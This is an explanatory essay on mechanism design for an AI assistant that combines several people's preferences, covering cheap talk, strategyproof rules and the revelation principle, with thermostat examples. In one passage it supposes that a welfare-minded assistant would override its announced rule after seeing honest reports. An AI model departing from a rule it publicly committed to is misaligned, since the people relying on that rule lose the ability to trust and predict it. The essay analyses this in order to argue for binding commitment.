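# Committing an AI assistant to incentive-compatible rules for combining people's preferences

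## Several people, one assistant, and what it means to commit

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules a group should use to make decisions when each member has private information and may gain by misstating it. Auctions and elections are the usual examples. An AI assistant that plans for a household, a team or a large population of users faces the same problem. It has to find out what each person wants, mostly by asking or watching, and then take one action that affects them all. If they disagree, someone may gain by misreporting what they want. One remedy is to commit the assistant in advance to a published rule for combining what people tell it, chosen so that nobody gains by lying. The alternative is to let the assistant listen and then use its judgement.

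### One person has no reason to mislead

With a single user the problem disappears, at least in theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as players in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person knows a parameter, θ, that determines how much every outcome is worth. The robot knows only how likely the various values of θ are. Both act, each sees what the other does, and at every step both receive the same reward, computed from θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this set-up.

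The person has a reason to be honest because they and the robot share a reward. If the robot has a false picture of θ, it pursues the wrong thing, and the person bears the whole loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person has a reason to teach the robot, even if that means giving up some reward at first. In their example, a person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips as a sign of strong preference will make 90 more, worth 46.8 to this person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2, provided the robot reads that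 choice as near-indifference.

That proviso matters because how a robot should interpret an action depends on what people with other values of θ would have done. The person and the robot can therefore misunderstand each other even when shared interests give neither a motive to deceive. In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) makes the general point about messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. If speaker and listener share the same interests, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither wants to deviate alone) in which the speaker reveals everything, but there is always another in which the messages carry no information.

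### Several people do

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, replaced the one human with N *principals*, people whose interests the assistant should serve. Each principal has their own reward function. The robot tries to maximise some combination of these, most simply their sum, so its goal no longer matches any one principal's. Each principal wants the robot to maximise their own reward, and can benefit from misleading it when this raises that reward at the others' expense. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that the game is no longer fully cooperative, and they show that this incentive to mislead arises when robots learn from demonstrations.

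A thermostat example shows how this happens. An assistant sets one temperature, from 10 to 30 °C, for three people who share a room and whose ideal temperatures are 18, 21 and 27. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the actual temperature and their ideal, so two degrees off is a loss of 4 and four degrees off is a loss of 16. Utility is the negative of the loss, and *welfare* is the sum of the three utilities. At temperature x, the total loss is 42 + 3(x − 22)², which is smallest at 22, the average of the ideals.

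If everyone reports honestly and the assistant averages the reports, it sets 22, and the person who likes 27 loses 25. If that person alone claims to like 30, the average becomes 23 and their loss falls by 9 to 16, while the other two together lose 12 more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes misreporting this way, as a loss that one participant imposes on the rest. The total loss rises from 42 to 45. This increase of 3 is the *welfare loss*, or how far the outcome falls below the best that honest information would have allowed.

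The example makes two assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Squared loss makes large discomforts count heavily, and adding up the losses treats a unit of discomfort as equally important no matter who feels it.

### What counts as a rule, and when honesty is safe

A *report* is whatever a principal tells or shows the assistant about their preferences, true or not, such as a typed number, a ranking, a rating or a demonstration. An *aggregation rule* is a function from everyone's reports to one outcome, and to payments if there are any. Averaging is one such rule. Another, "least misery", picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. For the thermostat it gives 22.5, midway between the two extreme ideals. A third rule takes the middle report, which gives 21. The three rules give different temperatures from the same honest reports, and the reports alone don't determine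 which temperature is right.

A rule is *strategyproof* if reporting honestly is at least as good for each person as reporting anything else, whatever the others report. Formally, let f(t, s) be the outcome when one person reports t and the others' reports are s. Then f is strategyproof if a person whose true preference is t likes f(t, s) at least as much as f(r, s), for every t, every alternative report r and every s. People therefore don't need to guess what the others will do when deciding what to report. Economists also call such a rule dominant-strategy incentive-compatible.

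*Bayesian incentive-compatible* is a weaker label. It means that honesty is best on average for a person who has correct beliefs about how the others' preferences are distributed and expects the others to be honest. A small auction, adapted from Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, shows how this differs from honesty always being best. Two people want one object, and each values it at an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. Whoever reports the higher value wins and pays half of that report. Someone with value a who reports r against an honest rival wins with probability r and then gains a − r/2. The average gain, r(a − r/2), is largest at r = a, so honesty is best on average. But a bidder with value 0.8 who learned that the rival had reported 0.2 would switch to 0.21 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4. An assistant's Bayesian guarantee therefore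 depends on its users having correct beliefs about one another, and it can fail if one user learns what another has reported.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

**No commitment.** The principals know their ideals and send messages. The assistant estimates the ideals from those messages and does whatever it thinks best given the estimate. With squared losses, the best choice is the average of the estimated ideals. Economists call this *cheap talk* when the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can verify them. Wolitzky stresses that the listener's inability to commit to a map from messages to actions defines the situation. An assistant in this position may suspect that a claim of 30 is exaggerated and adjust it downward, but then it will also adjust an honest 27 downward, and people who expect that have a reason to exaggerate further.

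Assistants built on large language models mostly work this way when several people use them. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers train these systems to satisfy one user, so the requests of several people usually reach the model combined into a single user's message. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three current models two people's ratings and asked for a joint choice, without saying how to combine them. When adding up the ratings and least misery favoured different options, the models named a single option between 93 and 98 per cent of the time, but they differed in which kind of outcome they tended to pick. All three applied either rule without error when Du told them which to use. The models can therefore apply a rule, but nothing commits them to one, and a user can't tell beforehand how a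 report will affect the choice.

**Commitment to a rule that people can manipulate.** Here somebody publishes an aggregation rule and binds the assistant to it, and the principals learn the rule before they report. The rule fixes the outcome, so the assistant has no discretion. This is a mechanism in the economist Leonid Hurwicz's sense. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) summarises his definition as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The definition does not require that honest reporting be in the participants' interest. If the published rule is averaging, the person who likes 27 can now count on a claim of 30 raising the average by one degree.

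In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when everyone reports strategically. They study weighted and unweighted averages with squared losses and a bounded range of reports, as in the thermostat example. If no two people share an ideal, then in every equilibrium without randomised reports, all but at most one of them report an extreme of the range. Anyone who doesn't gets exactly the outcome they wanted, though usually by misreporting too. For the thermostat, the equilibrium reports are 10, 23 and 30, and the temperature is 21. People don't need to know one another's ideals to reach the equilibrium. They only need to take turns adjusting their reports after seeing the others' latest ones.

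**Commitment to a strategyproof rule.** The order of moves stays the same, but the assistant must now set the temperature to the middle report, which is 21 if everyone is honest. If the person who likes 27 claims 30, the temperature stays at 21. They can change it only by reporting less than 21, which makes it colder. Likewise, the person who likes 18 can change it only by reporting more than 21, which makes it warmer. The person who likes 21 already has what they want.

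| What happens | Reports | Temperature | Losses of the people who like 18, 21 and 27 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, everyone honest | 18, 21, 27 | 22 | 16, 1, 25 | 42 |
| Averaging, one person exaggerates | 18, 21, 30 | 23 | 25, 4, 16 | 45 |
| Averaging, everyone plays strategically | 10, 23, 30 | 21 | 9, 0, 36 | 45 |
| Middle report, everyone honest | 18, 21, 27 | 21 | 9, 0, 36 | 45 |

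The last two rows have the same temperature and the same total loss, so strategyproofness brings no welfare gain here over an average that everybody games. It does let the assistant learn the true ideals, and nobody has to work out how far to exaggerate. With other ideals the comparison can go either way. For people who like 12, 13 and 14, strategic averaging ends at 14 with a total loss of 5, while the middle report gives 13 and a loss of 2, the best possible. For people who like 18, 24 and 27, strategic averaging ends at about 23.3, very close to the best compromise of 23, and the middle report does worse. Li and colleagues point out that organisations still average performance reviews and student evaluations of teaching even though they know people can game them, partly because an average is easy to explain and is the better estimate when people are honest.

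The thermostat example suggests that even a well-meaning assistant needs to be bound to its rule. Suppose the assistant announces that it will use the middle report, and everyone believes it and reports honestly. It then knows that the ideals are 18, 21 and 27, and that setting 22 instead of 21 would reduce the total loss from 45 to 42. An assistant that cares about total welfare and is free to change its mind will set 22. But people who foresee this will expect it to use the average, and the person who likes 27 will claim 30. People reported honestly only because they believed the assistant would not use their reports this way. To be committed, the assistant must therefore be unable to depart from the rule after the reports are in, even when departing would do more good on that occasion. Publishing the rule and intending to follow it are not enough.

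### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs can establish what follows if people pursue their own interests, calculate correctly and have preferences of a given shape. They can also show what is impossible, and the best-known impossibility theorem in the field leaves very few strategyproof rules when preferences may take any form. Proofs can't establish how often real people fit the assumptions. Simulations can estimate how large the effects are, but programmers decide how well the simulated people lie.

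People's ratings of AI systems record real disagreement, but it is harder to tell whether they record lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) holds that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Ratings alone are not enough to check this, because they don't show what the raters honestly thought. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter assigns each participant a preference and pays them according to it, and so knows what an honest report would have been. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey a substantial body of such experiments on cheap talk. However, the tasks are artificial and the sums are usually small.

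Field records, such as those from school admissions or auctions, involve real stakes and can show whether the operators followed their own rules. But they usually don't include people's true preferences, so researchers have to infer misreporting from choices that otherwise make no sense. Tests of current assistants measure how the models handle conflicting requests. In most of these tests, a script or another model plays the users, so the results are better evidence of how the assistant behaves than of how people would respond to it.

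## Theory without commitment: what talk alone can convey

An assistant that listens and then does what it thinks best can still learn something from people who would like to mislead it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn in the simplest case, with one speaker and one listener. Most later work on cheap talk builds on their model.

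### One speaker whose interests differ from the listener's

Suppose an assistant controls the heating in an archive and wants to minimise the squared distance between the temperature it sets and the one that would best preserve the documents. It knows only that every temperature from 10 to 30 °C is equally likely to be the best one. A technician knows the best temperature, but she has to work in the archive, so she wants it one degree warmer than that. She sends the assistant a cheap-talk message. The assistant works out what the message implies and sets the temperature it now thinks best.

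In equilibrium, the technician sends the messages that serve her best given how the assistant reacts, and the assistant reacts in the best way given what leads her to send each message. A word's meaning is therefore part of the equilibrium. For example, "mild" means whatever range of temperatures leads the technician to say "mild".

The technician can't report exact numbers honestly in equilibrium. If the assistant took her figure literally, she would report 21 when 20 is best. If it subtracted one degree to correct for this, she would add two. Coarse messages can still work because they rule out small exaggerations. Suppose she can say only "cool", for anything below 18, or "warm", for anything above. The assistant interprets these as the midpoints of the two ranges, 14 and 24. When the best temperature is exactly 18, she wants 19, which is halfway between 14 and 24, so she is indifferent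 between the two words. Below 18 she prefers to say "cool", and above it "warm". She would still like to overstate by one degree, but saying the wrong word would change the temperature by ten degrees.

The same reasoning determines the width of every range. Suppose a boundary lies at a, with a range of width v below it and one of width w above. The assistant reads the two messages as a − v/2 and a + w/2, and their midpoint is a + (w − v)/4. For the technician to be indifferent at the boundary, this must equal a + 1, so w = v + 4, and each range is four degrees wider than the one below it. Three ranges fit into the 20 degrees, with widths of about 2.7, 6.7 and 10.7. Four ranges wouldn't fit, because their widths would add up to more than 24. If she wanted the room five or more degrees too warm, even two ranges wouldn't fit and talk would convey nothing.

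Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium has this form. The speaker in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The theorem was correct, but their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

Coarse talk hurts the technician as well. The assistant's expected squared error is 33.3 with no message, 9.3 with two possible messages and 6.4 with three. Her own expected loss is always one more than the assistant's, so she loses 7.4 on average in the best equilibrium. If she could bind herself to tell the truth, she would lose only 1. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2025) found that, with two possible actions and a great many possible states of the world, a speaker gains nothing from committing in advance to a way of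 choosing messages under about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. They study commitment by the speaker, though, and the listener stays free to act as it likes.

The uninformative equilibrium that exists when interests are shared also exists here, and economists call it babbling. If the assistant ignores every message and sets 20, the technician gains nothing by sending informative messages, and if her messages are unrelated to the best temperature, the assistant loses nothing by ignoring them. For this reason, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) call finding an equilibrium trivial in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*. But they proved that, in games with finite lists of states and actions and no further structure, even approximating the best equilibrium for the speaker, or for total welfare, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Deciding whether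 the listener can do any better than under babbling is also NP-hard. The archive is easy only because temperatures lie on a line and the losses are squared distances.

### Three people and a thermostat

Each of the three people sharing the thermostat would be honest with an assistant that served them alone, so the trouble there doesn't come from a bias like the technician's. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, analysed this case with n people whose ideals are independent and uniformly distributed, and a decision maker who maximises the sum of their utilities but can't commit to a rule. His model applies directly to ideal temperatures between 10 and 30 °C.

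The assistant sets the temperature to the average of its three estimates, so changing its estimate of one person's ideal by a degree moves the temperature by only a third of a degree. Someone who likes 24, and expects the others to average 20, expects a temperature of about 21.3 if they are honest and the assistant believes them. To raise that to 24 they would have to claim 32, but the maximum is 30, so they claim 30. Someone who likes 16 claims 10 for the same reason. In a group of n, each person would like to claim an ideal n times as far from 20 as their real one. Kawamura proved that, with two or more people, no equilibrium reveals everyone's ideal exactly.

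Partial honesty is still possible, again through intervals. To find them, it helps to measure ideals from −1 (10 °C) to 1 (30 °C), so that 20 °C becomes 0. Let the boundaries between intervals be a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on, starting at −1. The assistant reads a message as the midpoint of its interval. The others' ideals are 0 on average, so a person expects their own message to produce a temperature of that midpoint divided by n. The others' messages make the actual temperature uncertain, but with squared losses this uncertainty adds the same amount to the person's expected loss whatever they say. They therefore only compare expected temperatures. A person whose ideal is exactly a(k) must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which means that a(k) lies halfway between the two expected temperatures:

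a(k) = ½ × [(a(k−1) + a(k))/2n + (a(k) + a(k+1))/2n]

Multiplying both sides by 4n and rearranging gives

a(k+1) = (4n − 2)a(k) − a(k−1)

With one person this becomes a(k+1) = 2a(k) − a(k−1), so the intervals all have the same width and can be as narrow as anyone likes, as they should be for a person who shares the assistant's goal. With three people the rule is a(k+1) = 10a(k) − a(k−1). It allows, for example, the boundaries −1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1, which divide the scale at 19, 20 and 21 °C. The four messages might be "much colder", "slightly colder", "slightly warmer" and "much warmer", which the assistant reads as 14.5, 19.5, 20.5 and 25.5 °C. Someone who likes 21 °C expects about 20.17 °C after saying "slightly warmer" and 21.83 °C after "much warmer", which are equally far from 21 °C, as the rule requires.

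The simplest informative equilibrium has two messages, "colder" for ideals below 20 and "warmer" for those above. The assistant reads them as 15 and 25. This works for a group of any size, because someone who can only say "warmer" can't exaggerate how much warmer. At the other extreme, Kawamura found an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, which get narrower towards 20. For three people, the boundaries above 20 are 30, 21.01, 20.10, 20.01 and so on, each about a tenth as far from 20 as the one before it, with a mirror image below 20. Everyone whose ideal is between 21.01 and 30 sends the same message, so nine people in ten send one of the two outermost messages.

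The welfare loss depends on how much uncertainty the intervals leave. If the assistant misses the average of the true ideals by d degrees, the group's total loss rises by 3d², or d² per person. Because d is the average of three independent errors, its expected square is a third of the expected squared error about one person's ideal. An interval w degrees wide leaves an expected squared error of w²/12. With no information, the interval is the whole scale and the loss per person is 400/(12 × 3), or 11.1. With two messages, it is 100/(12 × 3), or 2.78. Summing over the infinitely many intervals of the finest equilibrium gives a loss of 100(n − 1)/(3n(4n − 1)) per person for n people, which is 2.02 for three.

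| Messages | Boundaries between them (°C) | Temperatures the assistant reads them as (°C) | Expected welfare loss per person (squared degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that inform | – | 20 | 11.1 |
| Two | 20 | 15, 25 | 2.78 |
| Three | 19.1, 20.9 | 14.5, 20, 25.5 | 2.10 |
| Four | 19, 20, 21 | 14.5, 19.5, 20.5, 25.5 | 2.03 |
| Infinitely many | 18.99, 19.90, … 20.10, 21.01 | 14.5, 19.4, … 20.6, 25.5 | 2.02 |

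Most of the benefit comes from learning which side of 20 each person is on. A third message helps a little, and further messages add almost nothing. With the same distribution of ideals, an assistant bound to choose the middle report would lose 4.44 per person on average, even though everyone would report honestly. On expected welfare alone, talk can therefore beat a strategyproof rule in this example, provided that people play one of the informative equilibria.

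Kawamura proved that, before people learn their own ideals, they all expect to do better in an equilibrium with more intervals. A particular group can still do worse. With two messages, the three people who like 18, 21 and 27 say "colder", "warmer" and "warmer", and the assistant sets the temperature to about 21.7. Their total loss is 42.3, and the lowest possible is 42. In the finest equilibrium, the person who likes 21 falls just inside the interval that ends at 21.01, so the assistant estimates their ideal as 20.6. It sets the temperature to about 20.2, and the total loss is 51.9.

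### Honesty that depends on what people expect

The equilibrium with two messages depends heavily on what people believe about each other. Someone who likes 21 and knows nothing about the other two expects an average of 21.7 if they say "warmer" and 18.3 if they say "colder", so they prefer "warmer", which is also the honest answer. Now suppose they know that the other two will both say "warmer". Saying "warmer" too would give 25, while saying "colder" would give the average of 15, 25 and 25, which is 21.7 and much closer to 21. Anyone in this position whose ideal is below about 23.3 prefers to say "colder".

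This is the same weakness as in the auction where honest bidding was best only for a bidder who didn't know the rival's bid. It could arise with a shared assistant because people who live together often know who feels the cold, and in a group chat the last person to answer can read what the others have written. The assistant also has to discount each message exactly as much as people expect it to. If it takes "much warmer" as a request for 29 when the equilibrium reading is 25.5, people no longer have the incentives that made the messages informative.

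### Larger groups, and more than one decision

Exaggeration gets worse as the group grows, since each person has less influence. In the finest equilibrium, the loss is 73 per cent of the two-message loss for three people and 92 per cent for ten. Kawamura applies this to questionnaires with five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If ten people who share the thermostat answer this way, in equilibrium they choose the three middle answers less than 3 per cent of the time in total, so a "strongly" answer is little evidence of how strongly a person feels.

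On this basis, *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* recommends reading extreme ratings sceptically when there are many raters, and suggests considering yes-or-no questions instead. It cites the glut of one-star and five-star reviews online, and YouTube's switch from five stars to "like" and "dislike". Neither example is strong evidence for the theory. Customers with lukewarm opinions may not bother to write reviews, which would produce the same glut without any exaggeration.

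When everyone knows how ideals are distributed, a large group hardly needs to talk. The average of a thousand independent ideals will be very close to 20, so an assistant that sets 20 without asking anyone loses almost nothing per person. Talk matters in a large population when nobody knows whether these particular people tend to like it warm. *Eliciting information from a large population* (Kawamura, 2013) shows that in this case the decision maker can't identify the true distribution of preferences, however many people it samples. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it also gives each respondent less influence and so more reason to exaggerate. In Kawamura's 2008 version of this problem, people treat their own taste as a clue to everyone else's. Someone who likes 26 expects the others to average 23 rather than 20, and so exaggerates less but doesn't stop exaggerating. An equilibrium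 with two messages still exists.

The thermostat example involves one decision for everybody. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies a company with two divisions, each needing a decision that suits its local conditions but also fits with the other's. For example, each division might design a regional version of the same product. Each manager knows their division's local conditions and cares mostly about its profit. In one arrangement, the managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions and wants to maximise total profit. In the other, the managers talk to each other and each makes their own decision. In neither arrangement can anyone commit to respond to messages in a particular way, so the revelation principle does not apply. That theorem lets economists consider only rules under which people report honestly.

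Managers always tell headquarters more of the truth than they tell each other, because its goal is closer to each manager's than the other manager's is. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters increasingly ignores local conditions and imposes a compromise, so the managers exaggerate more in anticipation. Managers who decide for themselves exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because they need accurate information to avoid mismatched decisions. Alonso and colleagues found that, when the divisions are of equal size and need coordination equally, leaving the decisions with the managers is always better if their incentives are sufficiently aligned, even when coordination is extremely important. A well-meaning central planner can do worse than the people it plans for, because they know their own circumstances first-hand and it has to rely on what they say.

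### Several speakers who know the same thing

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that if the listener is uncertain about more than one dimension and can consult more than one informed speaker, full revelation is possible in almost all cases, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose the archive's documents need the right humidity as well as the right temperature, and two technicians know both. One always wants it warmer than is good for the documents, and the other always wants it drier. The assistant asks the first only about humidity and the second only about temperature. If losses are squared distances, the first technician has no reason to lie about humidity, because there she wants what the assistant wants and her answer can't affect the temperature. The same is true of the second technician, with humidity and temperature swapped. Even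 if the biases don't line up with temperature and humidity, the assistant can let each technician influence only a direction at right angles to that technician's own bias, as long as the two biases point in different directions. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports laboratory games built on this logic, which confirmed that listeners get more information from two senders than from one.

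But this requires both speakers to know the facts. Kawamura (2007), in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents*, points out that Battaglini's speakers, like those in several related papers, observe the same or correlated states of the world, and are best thought of as experts with different political or business interests. The people around the thermostat each know their own ideal temperature, and in the model nobody else does. An assistant could use Battaglini's method to find out when the boiler was last serviced, if two people know, but not to find out how warm one of them likes the room.

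### What a mediator or a promised payment adds

Sometimes talk conveys nothing even in the best equilibrium. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad, when both are equally likely. The customer wants to buy only if the product is good with probability at least 3/4, and the seller always wants a sale. The seller would send any message that persuaded the customer even if the product were bad, so the customer never buys.

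A trusted mediator can change this if a second person knows the quality. The mediator collects both people's messages and recommends an action, which the customer is free to ignore. Suppose the second person also always wants a sale, and the mediator recommends buying only if both report a good product. If the product is bad and one of them says so, the other cannot bring about a sale by lying. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to be honest, and the customer can then trust a recommendation to buy.

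Arieli and colleagues worked out exactly what two such speakers can convey when the listener chooses between two options, A and B. A plan specifies how likely the mediator is to recommend A in each state of the world. The speakers can be kept honest only if, whenever one prefers A in state X and the other prefers B in state Y, the plan makes A at least as likely in X as in Y. To see why, suppose the first speaker reports Y and the second reports X. Either the truth is X and the first is lying, or the truth is Y and the second is lying. The mediator can't tell which, so it must avoid rewarding either lie by recommending A with a probability no higher than the plan sets for X and no lower than it sets for Y, which is possible only if the condition holds. Arieli and colleagues proved that the condition is also sufficient to keep the speakers honest. The listener must also find the recommendation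 worth following.

This brings back a form of commitment, because the mediator has to apply its announced rule, although that rule binds only the recommendation and not the customer's decision. The honest equilibrium is also fragile in the sales example. When the product is bad, each informed person is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the mediator wouldn't notice if both lied. Arieli and colleagues note that the participants can usually reproduce a mediator's results by talking directly over private, authenticated channels, if they accept a small probability of error. Like Battaglini's method, though, the scheme uses what one speaker knows to check the other, so it can't work when each person knows only their own tastes.

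Noise can also help, even with a single speaker. Kawamura's 2007 paper reports earlier work on Crawford and Sobel's model in which randomly garbling messages made both sides better off than any equilibrium without noise, as long as the speaker's bias was not too large. Having many speakers can have a similar effect, because the listener then reacts only weakly to each message. Suppose the assistant wants the temperature that is good for people's health, and one of three housemates wants it three degrees warmer than is good for them. If 15.5 would be healthiest for that person, they want 18.5. They also expect the average to be 18.5 if they are honest, so they have no reason to lie. People whose healthiest temperature is well away from 15.5 still have a reason to lie.

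However, *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for almost all preferences, a cheap-talk outcome that involves randomisation is inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make one party better off without hurting the other. A speaker or listener who randomises must be indifferent between the results. For the outcome to be efficient, the other party would have to be indifferent between them too, which would be a coincidence. This standard of efficiency is demanding because it compares talk with every physically possible outcome, including ones that no arrangement could bring about among self-interested people.

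Another approach is for the speaker, the listener or both to promise payments before the speaker learns the state, as in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026). The amounts depend on the listener's action and on the true state, which someone verifies afterwards. For example, a shopkeeper might promise a refund if the product turns out to be defective, or a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair. The speaker still chooses what to say, and the listener still chooses what to do.

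Such promises do not always help. If the listener commits first and the speaker then makes promises, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total welfare, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than any in the original game. If the speaker commits first, even the worst equilibrium yields at least as much welfare as the best single action taken regardless of the state, but the best outcome may be unattainable. If both commit at once, they can end up in an equilibrium with less welfare than any equilibrium of plain talk, because each designs promises to steer the outcome in their own favor.

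All of Geffner's results depend on someone being able to establish the truth afterwards. People can eventually find out whether a repair worked or a product is defective. But if a housemate says they like 27 °C, no later inspection will reveal whether they really like 24 °C.

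## Theory with commitment: what a binding rule gains, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit

A binding rule can help even when the assistant listens to only one person. In the archive, the technician wants the room one degree warmer than is best for the documents, and the best talk equilibrium leaves an average squared error of 6.4. If the assistant instead binds itself to set the temperature one degree above whatever she reports, she gets exactly what she wants by honestly reporting the best temperature for the documents. The room is always one degree too warm for them, so the squared error is 1, and her own loss falls from 7.4 to zero. A cap of 29 °C lowers the average squared error slightly, to 0.93. But the rule works only if the assistant cannot break its promise, because after hearing an honest report of 20 °C it would rather set 20 °C than 21 °C.

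### The revelation principle

The assistant could use many other procedures, such as questionnaires, rounds of offers or a series of votes. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to study them one by one. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a planner that can commit can produce the same outcomes by asking people for their preferences directly, under a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium.

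The proof builds this rule out of the original procedure. In equilibrium, each person has a strategy, a plan of what to do for every preference they might have. The planner asks everyone for their preferences, works out what their strategies would have led them to do, and carries out the resulting outcome. If someone lies, the planner uses the action their strategy gives for the preferences they falsely reported. They could have taken that action themselves in the original procedure, and in equilibrium they would have gained nothing by it, so they gain nothing by lying to the planner.

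In the thermostat equilibrium with two messages, for example, the assistant reads "colder" as 15 and "warmer" as 25. Under the equivalent direct rule, the assistant asks everyone for their ideal temperature, replaces each number below 20 with 15 and each number above 20 with 25, and sets the thermostat to the average. For ideals of 18, 21 and 27, both procedures give 21.7.

Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that the direct rule is strategyproof only if each person's strategy in the original equilibrium was best whatever the others did. Otherwise, it is only Bayesian incentive-compatible, like the thermostat rule just described.

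The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973). Several economists, including Roger Myerson in 1979, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Myerson explains that the principle is useful because the equilibria of all possible games essentially coincide with the incentive-compatible rules, which are much easier to search. Nobody has to use the direct rule in practice; the Academy describes how researchers find the best one and then translate it back into a more realistic institution.

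The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes partial implementation, where at least one equilibrium gives the intended outcome, from full implementation, where the equilibria give exactly the intended outcomes. Even a strategyproof rule can fail to achieve full implementation. Suppose the assistant sets the room temperature to the middle of three people's reports, and all three report 30 °C. The room goes to 30 °C even if they would all like it cooler, and nobody has a reason to deviate alone because no single report can change the result.

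### Commitment can copy talk

Commitment cannot lower the best attainable welfare. The assistant could take its responses to each combination of messages in any talk equilibrium, publish them as a rule, and bind itself to that rule. People would then face the same choices as before, so the same messages would still be an equilibrium and would lead to the same outcomes. With the thermostat, the assistant could commit to its responses in the finest talk equilibrium, or to a better rule if it knew of one.

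This compares the best rule with the best talk equilibrium. An assistant that commits to a bad rule can do worse than one that listens and uses its judgement, and choosing a good rule may require knowing how people's preferences are distributed.

Requiring the rule to be strategyproof restricts the choice of rules further and can lower welfare. For three people with evenly spread ideal points, choosing the middle report loses more than twice as much welfare on average as the most informative talk equilibrium.

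### Why honesty fails without commitment

The proof of the revelation principle relies on the planner ignoring much of what people report. In the thermostat example, the direct rule collects each person's exact ideal temperature but uses only whether it is above or below 20. An assistant that could depart from the rule would use the exact figures, and people who expected this would exaggerate. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, identify the same difficulty in general. Under a direct rule, the designer learns a person's true preferences, and that person may have a reason to lie if the designer can't commit not to react to them.

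*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that part of the revelation principle still holds when one person has private information and the designer can commit to only part of the outcome. The designer can still do as well as possible by asking directly for the person's type. Honesty is one of the person's best choices, but the person may not always choose it.

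A numerical example in their follow-up, *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003), shows why. A worker is equally likely to be less able or more able, and only the worker knows which. At speed y, a less able worker produces 10y − y² for the employer and bears an effort cost of y²/5. A more able one produces 10y − y²/4 at a cost of y²/6. The employer can promise a wage for each report, but it can't commit to a speed, which it chooses afterwards.

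If workers always reported honestly, the employer would set speeds of 5 and 20, the best speeds for it once it knows each worker's type. A more able worker would need a wage of 67.5 to accept this, mainly to cover an effort cost of 66.7, and the employer would earn 26.25 on average. The employer would earn more, 27.2, by not asking workers their type, setting a speed of 8 and paying 12.8.

The best direct arrangement lies between these two. The employer promises 5 to anyone who reports being less able and 20 to anyone who reports being more able. More able workers tell the truth, while less able workers lie half the time, which they are willing to do because they break even with either report. One in three claims to be more able is therefore false, so the employer sets a speed of only 10 for workers who make that claim. The employer earns 27.5. It benefits from remaining partly ignorant because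 workers know it won't demand a speed of 20. If it could commit to the speeds as well as the wages, it would set speeds of about 4 and 12, everyone would report honestly, and it would earn about 40.1.

A device between the worker and the employer can restore honest reporting. The worker tells the device the truth, and the device sometimes passes on the wrong type. Bester and Strausz show that such a device can reproduce the arrangement that earns 27.5, and that the best device earns more. Doval and Skreta extended this approach to repeated dealings with one informed person. In their version, the device passes on only a probability for each possible type, so the designer decides in advance how much to learn. An assistant could do the same by having separate software collect the raw reports and pass on only a summary, provided that the assistant can't read the originals.

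*Contracting for information under imperfect commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2008) studies a listener that can commit to paying for advice but not to how it uses the advice. The paper finds that the listener should never pay for full revelation, even though payment could secure it.

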